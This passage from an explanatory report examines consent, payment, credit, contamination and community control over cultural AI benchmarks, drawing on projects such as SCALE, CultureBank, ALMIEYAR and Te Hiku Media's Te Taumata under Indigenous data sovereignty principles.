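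A direct test would need to match community-sourced and web-derived questions by place, topic and format, then have the same people grade the answers to both. GPT-5's rank in Samiksha depended heavily on how people judged the answers, so if the two sets were graded differently, a difference in model rankings could come from the grading rather than the questions.

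## What do contributors agree to, and what do they receive?

Every community-sourced test depends on people agreeing to share what they know. Suppose the woman from the hill district who told researchers about a nettle soup for new mothers also gives them her family's recipe. She can refuse at the start, but her control over the recipe shrinks as the project goes on.

| Stage | What she needs to know | What she can still stop |
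|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Who is collecting, for what purpose, at what pay and under what licence | Everything |
| Submission and checking | Who will read the recipe, and whether her name stays attached to it | Use of the recipe, if the project can tell which entry is hers |
| Trial runs on models | Whether an AI company will receive the questions | Further runs, but not copies already sent |
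| Public release | Where the test will appear and who may reuse it | Inclusion in later official versions |
| Copying and training | Which companies have used it, which she will probably never learn | Almost nothing |

A test can leak during trial runs, which is easy to overlook. Researchers can run an open model on their own computers, but to test a closed one they have to send the questions to whoever hosts it. Bhat and colleagues favoured open models for Samiksha for this reason, but made an exception for GPT-5. SCALE's demonstration largely avoided the problem because its questions were too general to reveal what was in the collection.

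### What three projects told people

Contributors to SCALE received details about compensation and data use before they agreed. Stepanyan and colleagues worked through vendors, which also had to prevent leaks of personal information. Stepanyan and colleagues don't mention a right to withdraw, which would be hard to provide for a list of dish names unless the vendor had recorded who supplied each one. The woman with the recipe might not know whom to contact, since she would have dealt with the vendor, not Google.

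Stepanyan and colleagues describe SCALE as a tool for evaluating and steering models, and note that such collections can also support training. They don't reproduce the consent wording, so it is unclear whether contributors knew about all these uses. Someone who agreed to help test AI systems might reasonably object to helping a company improve its product for the same fee.

The North Korea study had a more careful consent procedure. Park and colleagues first sent people written instructions that explained the tasks, the risks and how the team would use their answers. After recruitment, the team explained the same points aloud and asked for consent on a separate form. Participants could stop at any time, and the team promised to destroy all data from anyone who withdrew during the study.

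That promise can be kept only for a limited time. Park and colleagues also promised to destroy personal information after the research period, which protects defectors but removes the record of who reviewed what. By then the questions are on a public website. The published account of the consent procedure describes research use but doesn't mention that companies could train models on the result.

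*ALMIEYAR* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest terms, for a speech recognition test in 17 Arabic dialects. Native speakers described pictures of local food, festivals and markets aloud. Their consent forms named the licence, the planned redistribution and the right to withdraw before publication. The forms were in the speaker's own dialect, and the team read them aloud where literacy was uneven. Ending the right to withdraw at publication is more honest than promising an open-ended right that nobody could honour.

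*ALMIEYAR* also separates two kinds of contributor. Coordinators from each dialect community chose the pictures, recruited and supervised speakers, and checked the final transcripts, so they became co-authors with a say in the paper. The speakers made a single set of recordings, for which they were paid and, if they agreed, acknowledged by name. This division follows standard rules for academic authorship and seems fair for the work involved, but it gave the speakers less influence than the coordinators over a test made up of the speakers' own voices.

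### CultureBank: posts whose authors never volunteered

All three projects at least asked their contributors, whereas *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected what people had already posted. The researchers used TikTok's official research service to obtain 34,000 posts and 720,000 English comments with hashtags such as "#cultureshock", and later processed 528,000 Reddit comments. Language models extracted claims about how groups behave, such as that people in Japan don't tip, and merged similar ones into about 23,000 summaries, each based on at least five claims.

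The people who wrote those posts were talking to other users. Shi and colleagues complied with the platforms' terms, removed personal information and filtered out offensive material, but they don't describe asking the posters or paying them. Accepting a platform's terms is weak evidence that someone wanted to help build a cultural database. Deleting a comment later also wouldn't remove its content from the database, which stores it only as part of a summary.

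The harm to any one person is probably small, since a summary of five similar remarks about tipping identifies nobody. The stronger objection is that the people who wrote the remarks could not correct how a model interpreted them. The model could treat someone's joke about their own relatives as evidence about a whole nationality. Shi and colleagues found that about 15% of a sample of their summaries gave no meaningful cultural insight, and had no way to ask the writers what they had meant.

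They also used separate portions of the collection to test and train models. This is sound research practice, but it shows that the same file can serve as a test or a training set, depending only on what the user intends.

### Why publishing a test can spoil it

Consent to evaluation differs from consent to ordinary research mainly because of contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. A published test becomes less useful each time a model trains on it, while a published survey stays valid however many people read it.

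Suppose a model knows 40% of the dishes in a test and has also memorised 30% of the published answers, without regard to which ones it already knew. It answers 40% of the questions from general knowledge and 30% of the remaining 60% from memory, so it scores 58%. If k is the share it knows and c the share it has memorised, then:

score = k + (1 − k) × c

Researchers could estimate c if they had kept back a set of equally hard questions. The model would score 40% on those, so c = (0.58 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.30. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell this model from one that would score 58% on unseen questions about the dishes.

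Contamination can partly benefit the woman with the recipe, because a model that has memorised her answer can tell a new mother about the soup, which may be what she wanted. But a developer who sees the higher score might assume that the model has also learned the district's other dishes and decide that the district needs no further attention. And if she agreed only to evaluation, a company has used her knowledge for a purpose she never accepted.

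### What can keep a test out of training data

The most effective protection is to publish only a few sample questions and have a trusted organisation run the rest. This keeps the answers private and lets contributors withdraw their questions for as long as the test is in use. However, outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes, and neither can the community unless the organisation gives it access. Testing a closed model still means sending the questions to its developer, so the organisation needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them.

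Gated access, where people must apply for a copy, is a weaker version of the same idea. Stepanyan and colleagues offered SCALE on request before peer review and planned to put it on a public website afterwards. The main benefit of gating is that the project has a list of recipients, so it can at least write to them if a contributor withdraws. But if even one recipient uploads the file elsewhere, the project may no longer be able to reach everyone who has a copy.

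A licence can prohibit training, but many projects choose permissive licences because they want other researchers to use their work. Ghahroodi and colleagues plan a permissive release and discourage people from training on the recordings. This is only a request unless the licence itself forbids training. With a prohibition, the project would have grounds to complain about a breach, but would still have to discover it and pay for a dispute.

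Some test builders also put a marker string, a unique sequence of random characters, in every file. Developers can then avoid test material by searching for the string and discarding any page that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. The method relies on developers to cooperate, and it fails when someone pastes a question into a forum without the marker. A model that can't reproduce the string may therefore still have trained on test questions.

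These methods work best together. A project could publish a small sample with markers, keep most of the items hidden and replace some of them each year. None of this helps once a model has learned an item. The developer would then have to retrain the model without that item or try to suppress what the model learned from it, and the contributor usually can't find out whether the model has learned it.

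### Why data protection law gives little help

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives contributors in Europe a qualified right to have their personal data erased, but it covers only information about an identified or identifiable person. For example, it covers a record that a named woman cooked nettle soup for her daughter, but not the statement that families in her district cook nettle soup for new mothers, even if she was the only source.

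Removing names therefore protects contributors' privacy but also ends most of their legal control. Copyright doesn't restore much of that control, because it may protect the way she wrote the recipe down but doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. Neither law gives the district a general right over knowledge that its residents share.

Some contributions remain personal. The recordings in *ALMIEYAR* are harder to anonymise than a list of dishes because a voice can identify the speaker. Ghahroodi and colleagues report about 50 minutes of speech per dialect and the same per speaker. Taken literally, these figures imply roughly one speaker per dialect, so a named acknowledgement could reveal whose voice it is.

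Totals can also identify people. For each stereotype in SPICE, Dev and colleagues publish how many students submitted it and how many of those belonged to each region, gender, religion and caste group. When only one student submitted a stereotype, the totals reveal that student's demographic details. About 4% of the participants, or about 26 people across eight universities, belonged to Scheduled Tribes, an official category for many of India's Indigenous communities. With so few people in the group, a classmate might be able to guess who wrote an entry. Combining the figures for rarely submitted stereotypes would reduce this risk.

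### Payment

Payment varies widely, and many projects leave out the hours that readers would need to judge it.

| Project | Contributors | Payment | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DOSA* | Players of the guessing game | 500-rupee voucher for 60 to 90 minutes | 333–500 rupees |
| SPICE | Students | 1,000 rupees for about half an hour | About 2,000 rupees |
| Samiksha | Paid data workers | "Substantially above" the Indian minimum wage | Not reported |
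| Samiksha | Civil society organisations | None | None |
| North Korea study | Four defectors and a specialist | About 1.56 million won in total | Not reported |
| *ALMIEYAR* | Recorded speakers | Based on local minimum wages | Promised with the data |
| Cross-border study | Nine annotators | None | None |

SPICE paid four to six times as much per hour as DOSA's game, although both drew on students in India and appeared within a year of each other. The difference may reflect the projects' budgets more than the value of the work. DOSA paid in Amazon vouchers, which are less useful than cash for expenses such as rent. It paid the same amount for the survey as for the game but doesn't report how long the survey took.

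After the game, the researchers asked players for more artifacts, and these additions make up more than half of DOSA. The paper mentions no separate payment for them, so the players may have received nothing extra. A bonus for each accepted addition would reward that knowledge, but it would also encourage people to invent things. Paying for a longer session would be safer.

The North Korea study's total payment was small for the amount of work. Two people reviewed each of the 1,765 questions, so it comes to about 440 won a review. To earn South Korea's 2026 minimum wage of 10,320 won an hour, a reviewer would have had to finish a question roughly every two and a half minutes. Some checks were probably quick, but judging a physics problem in two translations could easily take longer. Park and colleagues did pay reviewers whether or not they agreed with the team, which is good practice because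 a reviewer who fears losing the fee has a reason to approve everything.

Some of the best-qualified contributors were not paid. Sun and colleagues required both community membership and training in ethnology, but relied on unpaid volunteers. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources might keep civil society organisations from taking part intensively, but they did not pay the ones that advised on Samiksha. Larger organisations are likely to find it easier to donate staff time, so unpaid consultation may also bias the advice.

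### Credit

Credit can partly make up for low pay, but its value depends on who receives it. Co-authorship helps a graduate student who coordinates a dialect team, while a farmer would probably prefer money. SEA-VL offered points towards co-authorship, which probably appealed to researchers more than to anyone else. The civil society organisations involved in Samiksha received no fee, and they got no authorship either, since its listed authors all belong to Microsoft, Karya or the Collective Intelligence Project.

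Credit can also conflict with safety, because some contributors, such as defectors, may need anonymity. Others, such as a cook who shares a recipe, may be proud to see their names beside their work. Projects should therefore ask each person separate questions about payment, public credit and future contact. *ALMIEYAR* comes closest to this by making acknowledgement by name optional.

### Is this participation or extraction?

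Critics argue that involving people in this way can leave the balance of power unchanged. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents limited or poorly rewarded involvement as shared power. Later work, including *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Delgado, Yang and colleagues, found that most participatory AI projects consult people without letting them make the important decisions.

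Much of this criticism applies here. DOSA and SPICE paid people for pieces of information, which is participation as work. The organisations in Samiksha influenced the topics and the rubric, but the researchers decided how to combine their advice. Google or Microsoft researchers helped lead all of these projects. Both companies sell AI models that could improve as a result, and they can use the knowledge indefinitely after paying the contributor once.

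Calling every such project extractive would go too far, however. One recipe adds almost nothing to the value of a model, so a large royalty for each item would be hard to justify. People may also take part because they want chatbots to stop getting their culture wrong. The charge is strongest where contributors had no say over reuse and received nothing afterwards, since a project could easily let them choose on the consent form whether their work is used for evaluation or training, and send them the results in their own language.

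Defenders reply that tests expose failures that companies would otherwise ignore. *ALMIEYAR* is the first published speech recognition test for Ahwazi Arabic, which 3 to 5 million people in Iran speak. Without a test, speakers can complain that voice software misunderstands them but have no figures to show a developer. The best system in the study had an overall word error rate of 35%, or about 35 wrong, missing or added words per 100 spoken. Its rate was 50% for Egyptian Arabic, which researchers have studied far more than most dialects.

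This is a good reason to build tests, but a published failure helps the community only if someone fixes it, and there is little evidence that this happens. The Basque case is the most encouraging, because the research centre that helped build BertaQA also trained open models that did much better on it. But the centre works in the Basque Country and had its own reasons to improve them, and BertaQA's questions came from websites, so the case doesn't show that people who contribute to a company's test get a better product.

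Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that cultural data can improve a model. Training raised the score of Mixtral, an open model, from 66.9 to 68.7 on held-out parts of CultureBank. On a separate test of American and Indian cultural knowledge, one training method raised Mixtral's scores slightly, but the method that did best on CultureBank lowered them from about 60 to 56. Neither test measured whether the people who wrote the posts benefited.

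None of the projects in the payment table reports whether models later improved for its contributors. Finding out would require a comparison, because models are improving for almost everyone. Suppose a model's score for the hill district rises from 40% to 60% in the two years after a test appears, while its score for a similar district without a test rises from 42% to 58%. General progress would explain about 16 of the 20 points, leaving 4 that might be due to the test. Researchers would need to make this comparison with questions they had set aside before the first release and never published, because a model could gain those 4 points by memorising published ones.

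## Can a community control a test built from its knowledge?

The woman from the hill district can decide for herself whether to share her family's soup recipe. But suppose a young man from the same district offers a researcher an account of an initiation ceremony. He has been through it, he understands the consent form, and he wants AI models to know about his culture. The elders who lead the ceremony hold that nobody may describe it to outsiders. If the researcher uses his account, everyone else who shares the ceremony loses control of it without having agreed. If the researcher turns it down, the elders have in effect overruled a man who wanted to talk about his own life.

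A consent form records only the answer of the person who signs it, so it can't settle whether the community agrees. Many Indigenous organisations therefore call for collective consent, which a community gives through its own institutions in addition to the consent of individuals. They see it as part of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them and their knowledge.

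### CARE, OCAP and Article 31

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 31, which *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) quotes in part, states that Indigenous peoples have the right "to maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The article lists medicines, oral traditions, designs and games as examples, so it covers much of the material in a cultural test.

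First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) to assert control over how others collect and use information about them. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that OCAP predates the CARE principles and helped shape them.

Researchers drafted CARE at a workshop in Botswana in 2018 in response to the open data movement, whose FAIR principles call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticizes FAIR for encouraging sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. The table applies all three texts to a benchmark, with short definitions of CARE taken from the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles*.

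| Principle | What a test builder would have to do |
|---|---|
| CARE: collective benefit | Show how the community will gain from the results |
| CARE: authority to control | Let the community's institutions approve, change or withdraw items |
| CARE: responsibility | Report to the community on who uses the test and for what |
| CARE: ethics | Put people's wellbeing first at every stage, including after release |
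| OCAP: ownership | Treat the collection as belonging to the community |
| OCAP: control | Let the community direct the collection from start to finish |
| OCAP: access | Give the community the items and results, wherever they are |
| OCAP: possession | Keep the files where the community physically controls them |
| Article 31 | Ask the people concerned before using their heritage, even if one member has offered it |

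None of these binds an AI company on its own. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the CARE and OCAP standards bind a company only when a law, funder or contract requires them. Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

Contracts can give a community some control. The Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* sets out terms for the use, ownership and control of Māori cultural knowledge and map data, and a test builder could sign a similar agreement. Permits can help too. Azin and colleagues needed a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute for their work with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic.

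A community can control a test built from its knowledge only if the test builder records which community each item came from. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) argues that New Zealand's universities can't track the Māori research data they hold and so don't know how much of it exists. A test builder without these records will have the same problem when a community asks for its items back.

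### Te Taumata: a speech test that stays with its community

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. It has broadcast and archived interviews with native speakers since the 1990s to help revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. Transcribing thousands of hours of audio by hand was slow, so the station built its own speech recognition model. It trained the first version on nearly 400 hours of recordings from a community campaign.

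The station could have measured its model with FLEURS, a public speech test in about 100 languages. Translators had put sentences from Wikipedia into each language, and speakers then read them aloud. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, assessed the Māori part as they would assess a student's work, and they found it extremely poor:

- Only four people seem to speak in it, and two of them pronounce Māori badly.
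- The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy.
- The text mentions Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago.
- Some speakers misread their sentences. One says *haehae* where the text has *hiahia*, so a model that wrote down exactly what the speaker said would lose marks.

Duncan and colleagues give examples of faulty sentences but no error rate, so it is hard to tell how many there are. But even if every sentence is correct, four speakers are too few to represent a language community.

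They built their own test, Te Taumata, mostly from the station's archive. Their specialists knew the archive and the family histories of the people in it, which helped them choose speakers for particular reasons.

| Group | Speakers | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers born before 1930 | 4 | They learned Māori at home with little influence from English |
| Newer first-language speakers | 6 | They learned as children, often in Māori-language schools |
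| Second-language learners | 6 | They are among the likeliest users of the software |
| Speakers of New Zealand English | 8 | Most speech software is trained on other accents |
| People who switch between the two languages | 13 | Switching is common in everyday Māori speech |

The paper describes six newer speakers, but its total of 37 implies twelve, so the table assumes six in each of the two newer groups. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript. When the audio was unclear, the two agreed on the wording.

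| | FLEURS, Māori part | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,211 | 4,835 |
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Words | 30,794 | 89,277 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |

The vocabulary figures overstate the difference in Māori, because Te Taumata also contains English and is longer, and longer texts nearly always have more different words. Repetition is a better comparison, since each FLEURS sentence appears about three times, while almost none in Te Taumata repeats. Te Taumata also has many replies of one or two words, such as *āe* ("yes"), because people talk that way in conversation.

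The model's word error rate on Te Taumata has fallen from 27% in the first version to 10%. As it improved on the oldest native speakers, it became slightly worse on newer first-language speakers and on people who switched languages. The team accepted this because the community's main aim was to restore the native sound. A company would probably have made the opposite choice, because there are far more newer speakers.

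The model also did progressively worse on FLEURS as it got better on the native speakers. A team that relied on FLEURS would have discarded the version the community wanted, much as a test of global trivia would have counted against the Basque-trained Llama. Duncan and colleagues attribute the decline to the lack of native-sounding speech in FLEURS. That is plausible, but they had also begun to train on transcribed recordings from the archive. The model may simply have become specialised in radio interviews, which would lower its error rate on a test drawn from the same archive.

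Outsiders can't check Te Taumata because Te Hiku Media doesn't release the test. Te Hiku Media designed it for its own language community and wants to protect that community's sovereignty, though it collaborates with others who work on Māori speech recognition.

People who gave radio interviews decades ago could hardly have agreed to have them used in an AI test, and some of the elders in the archive have died. Duncan and colleagues say they use data collected with proper permissions, but they don't describe how the speakers or their families gave permission. *Respectful Handling of Data*, a university course page for BIOSCI 738, reproduces a Māori data principle that calls for free, prior and informed consent, with stronger governance where consent is less well defined. Te Hiku Media's elders, trustees and tribes can provide that governance for old recordings, but their approval shouldn't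 override a living speaker's objection.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner, and decides requests for access according to Māori custom. On this basis, it publishes several versions of a Kaitiakitanga licence (*kaitiakitanga* is Māori for guardianship). The version for its speech tools prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. According to Kukutai, anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement to respect these limits.

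Under an open licence, by contrast, the owner gives everyone permission in advance. Creative Commons, which writes the most common open licences, makes them irrevocable, so a community that later changes its mind can't withdraw permission from people who already have a copy. Te Hiku Media's licence is explicitly unfinished, and the station can revise it. The station's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription tool, doesn't allow others to use the licence itself without approval.

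The station opposes open release, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open data, while large companies can use it immediately. Creative Commons concedes that its licences cannot prevent extractive reuse once material is open.

There is some evidence that people use the licence. A New Zealand government lab made it the default for cultural content, with the station's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Azin and colleagues report that Te Hiku Media has also turned down corporate offers to buy its recordings. There is much less evidence of enforcement. A signed agreement gives the station a claim against whoever signed it, but companies that scrape Māori speech from the web haven't signed one. The nearest example of enforcement in Azin and colleagues' account is from Canada, where the Algonquian Dictionaries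 Project demanded that AI repositories delete data taken without permission. Azin and colleagues don't report whether the repositories complied.

### African licences with different terms for different users

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, is a compromise between guardianship and openness. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) argues that identical terms are unfair when users have very unequal resources. Under their licence, users in Africa and in other countries that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income get ordinary open terms. Users in high-income countries must first give a benefit that the data's provider has chosen, such as money, computing power or training.

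*NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the licence covered only one dataset, DhoNam. It contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski considers enforcement an open question because someone has to monitor who uses the data and whether they have provided the benefit.

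NOODL is better suited to sharing the gains from training data than to protecting a test. Its terms let a developer in Kenya or India train on the data freely. They also exempt China, so a small British university would owe the community something while Alibaba would not. Esethu, a licence that the African research lab Lelapa AI based on NOODL, avoids this anomaly by separating uses in Africa from uses elsewhere. Communities can't always choose their licence, because funders often require fully open licences for work they fund.

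### A Hawaiian test with outside help

A community can keep a test closed and still let outsiders work on it. KĀʻEO, a set of school tests for pupils who learn entirely in Hawaiian, measures children rather than AI models, but its staff have a problem that any closed test could face. Their lead statistician can't read Hawaiian, and the people who write the questions aren't statisticians. When strong pupils do no better than weak ones on a question, the statistician can see that something is wrong but can't tell what it is.

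*Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes how the team used AI tools to examine 58 such questions. Google's NotebookLM analysed the questions and their statistics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the results into plain reports. KĀʻEO staff had to approve every report before the question writers saw it. The approval step was necessary because NotebookLM treated as mistakes some grammatical constructions that Hawaiian speakers value as signs of skill.

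The programme's policy keeps the data under community control and rules out commercial or external research use. But the questions went into a Google workspace, and the team relied on the workspace's privacy settings to delete the session histories. Claude had no direct access to the secure test materials. The programme thus kept control over decisions about the data but did not have possession of it in OCAP's sense. A community that wants both needs its own computers. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a Māori organisation's plan to build a storage network for this purpose in New Zealand.

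### Should the test be closed?

The main reason to close a test is that release is almost impossible to undo. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained the speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell asked in *Māori language governance & removal* for a version retrained without the Māori recordings. The reply was that only OpenAI could do this, because nobody else had the training data. The suggested alternative was to block the model from choosing Māori as its output language. That would hide what the model had learned without removing it, and anyone running their own copy could lift the block.

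A closed test also stays out of training data, and it gives the community some bargaining power because developers have to ask before using it.

A closed test is harder to trust. Te Hiku Media builds a speech model and also owns the test that measures it, so readers have to take its word that the test is fair. Companies that write their own tests have the same conflict of interest, but others can at least inspect the ones they publish. Developers may also ignore a test they can't download. According to the discussion on Hugging Face, OpenAI evaluated Whisper on FLEURS, the freely available test that Duncan and colleagues found so poor. Most developers will probably keep using FLEURS if the better test is closed.

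Secrecy can hurt the community as well. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku Media's account of its work, warns that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from their own descendants.

Most of these objections apply less if the community runs the test itself and publishes only the scores. Te Hiku Media already does much of this. It ran Whisper and a Meta model on Te Taumata, which it could do on its own machines because OpenAI and Meta had released the models for download. The published charts show results for OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper on FLEURS but not on Te Taumata, which suggests the station avoided sending its recordings to OpenAI. To test closed models, a community would still need the developer to agree not to keep the questions.

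An outside auditor could make the scores more credible without seeing the whole test. Suppose an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and checks 50 randomly chosen questions out of 1,000. If all 50 are sound, readers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the questions are faulty, because if 6% were faulty, the chance of finding none would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. The auditor should speak the language and not work for the community's organisation. If some questions are too sensitive for any outsider to see, the community could exclude them from the audit and report their scores separately.

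The community would also have to limit how often each developer can use the test. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good and would each score 60% on a very long test. If a developer tries them all on a hidden test of 400 questions and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 65% by luck alone. A developer who advertised that score would be overstating the model's ability, even though the questions had stayed hidden.

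Complete secrecy and complete openness would both be hard to justify for most communities. A sensible default is to publish a small sample of harmless questions, keep the rest on the community's own machines, and let an auditor check them.

### Who decides when there is no recognised institution?

Te Hiku Media could act for its community because it had the backing of elders, trustees and five tribes. Even in this case, who should decide depends on the knowledge involved. Brown and colleagues suggest that authority may lie with a tribe, a subtribe or another Māori collective. A tribe shouldn't approve the release of a ceremony that belongs to one of its subtribes, and the five far-northern tribes can't decide for speakers of other Māori dialects.

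The hill district has no such body, and neither do most of the groups in this report, such as Nigerian cooks or Indian students. Projects have found partial substitutes. Azin and colleagues worked with an Inuit heritage society, their partner for more than a decade. The DhoNam project let the dataset's contributors choose its licence, though they were a tiny share of Dholuo speakers and nobody had elected them.

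A temporary panel is probably the best option for a group like the hill district, if its powers are narrow. It could keep items out of one test but couldn't permanently sign away the district's knowledge. The researchers should publish how they chose its members and include people who practise the custom in question. Most items wouldn't need the panel. One cook's consent is enough for an item about the soup, for example, if every family cooks it.

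Collective control can also be abused. Elders who may rightly protect a secret ceremony might also want to stop a woman from describing how her family forced her to marry. A panel should therefore be able to withhold restricted knowledge but not a member's account of mistreatment. In the young man's case, the researcher should leave out the ceremony, because that removes only one item from the test, while disclosing the ceremony could never be undone.

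### The right to refuse

Some communities may not want a test at all. If Article 31 gives a people control over its knowledge, that control has to include saying no. Test builders can easily respect a refusal by leaving the community out.

If a community refuses to contribute to a test, models will still describe it from what outsiders have written, and nobody will measure how often they are wrong. A community might therefore refuse a test of a model's knowledge of it but accept a test of how the model behaves. For example, a tester could ask about a restricted ceremony and mark the model down for inventing details or presenting guesses as fact. The scorer wouldn't need a true description of the ceremony, although even its name could be too sensitive to use.

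A project should also record that a community declined, if the community agrees. Otherwise the next team will see only a gap in coverage and may try to fill it by finding another young man willing to talk.
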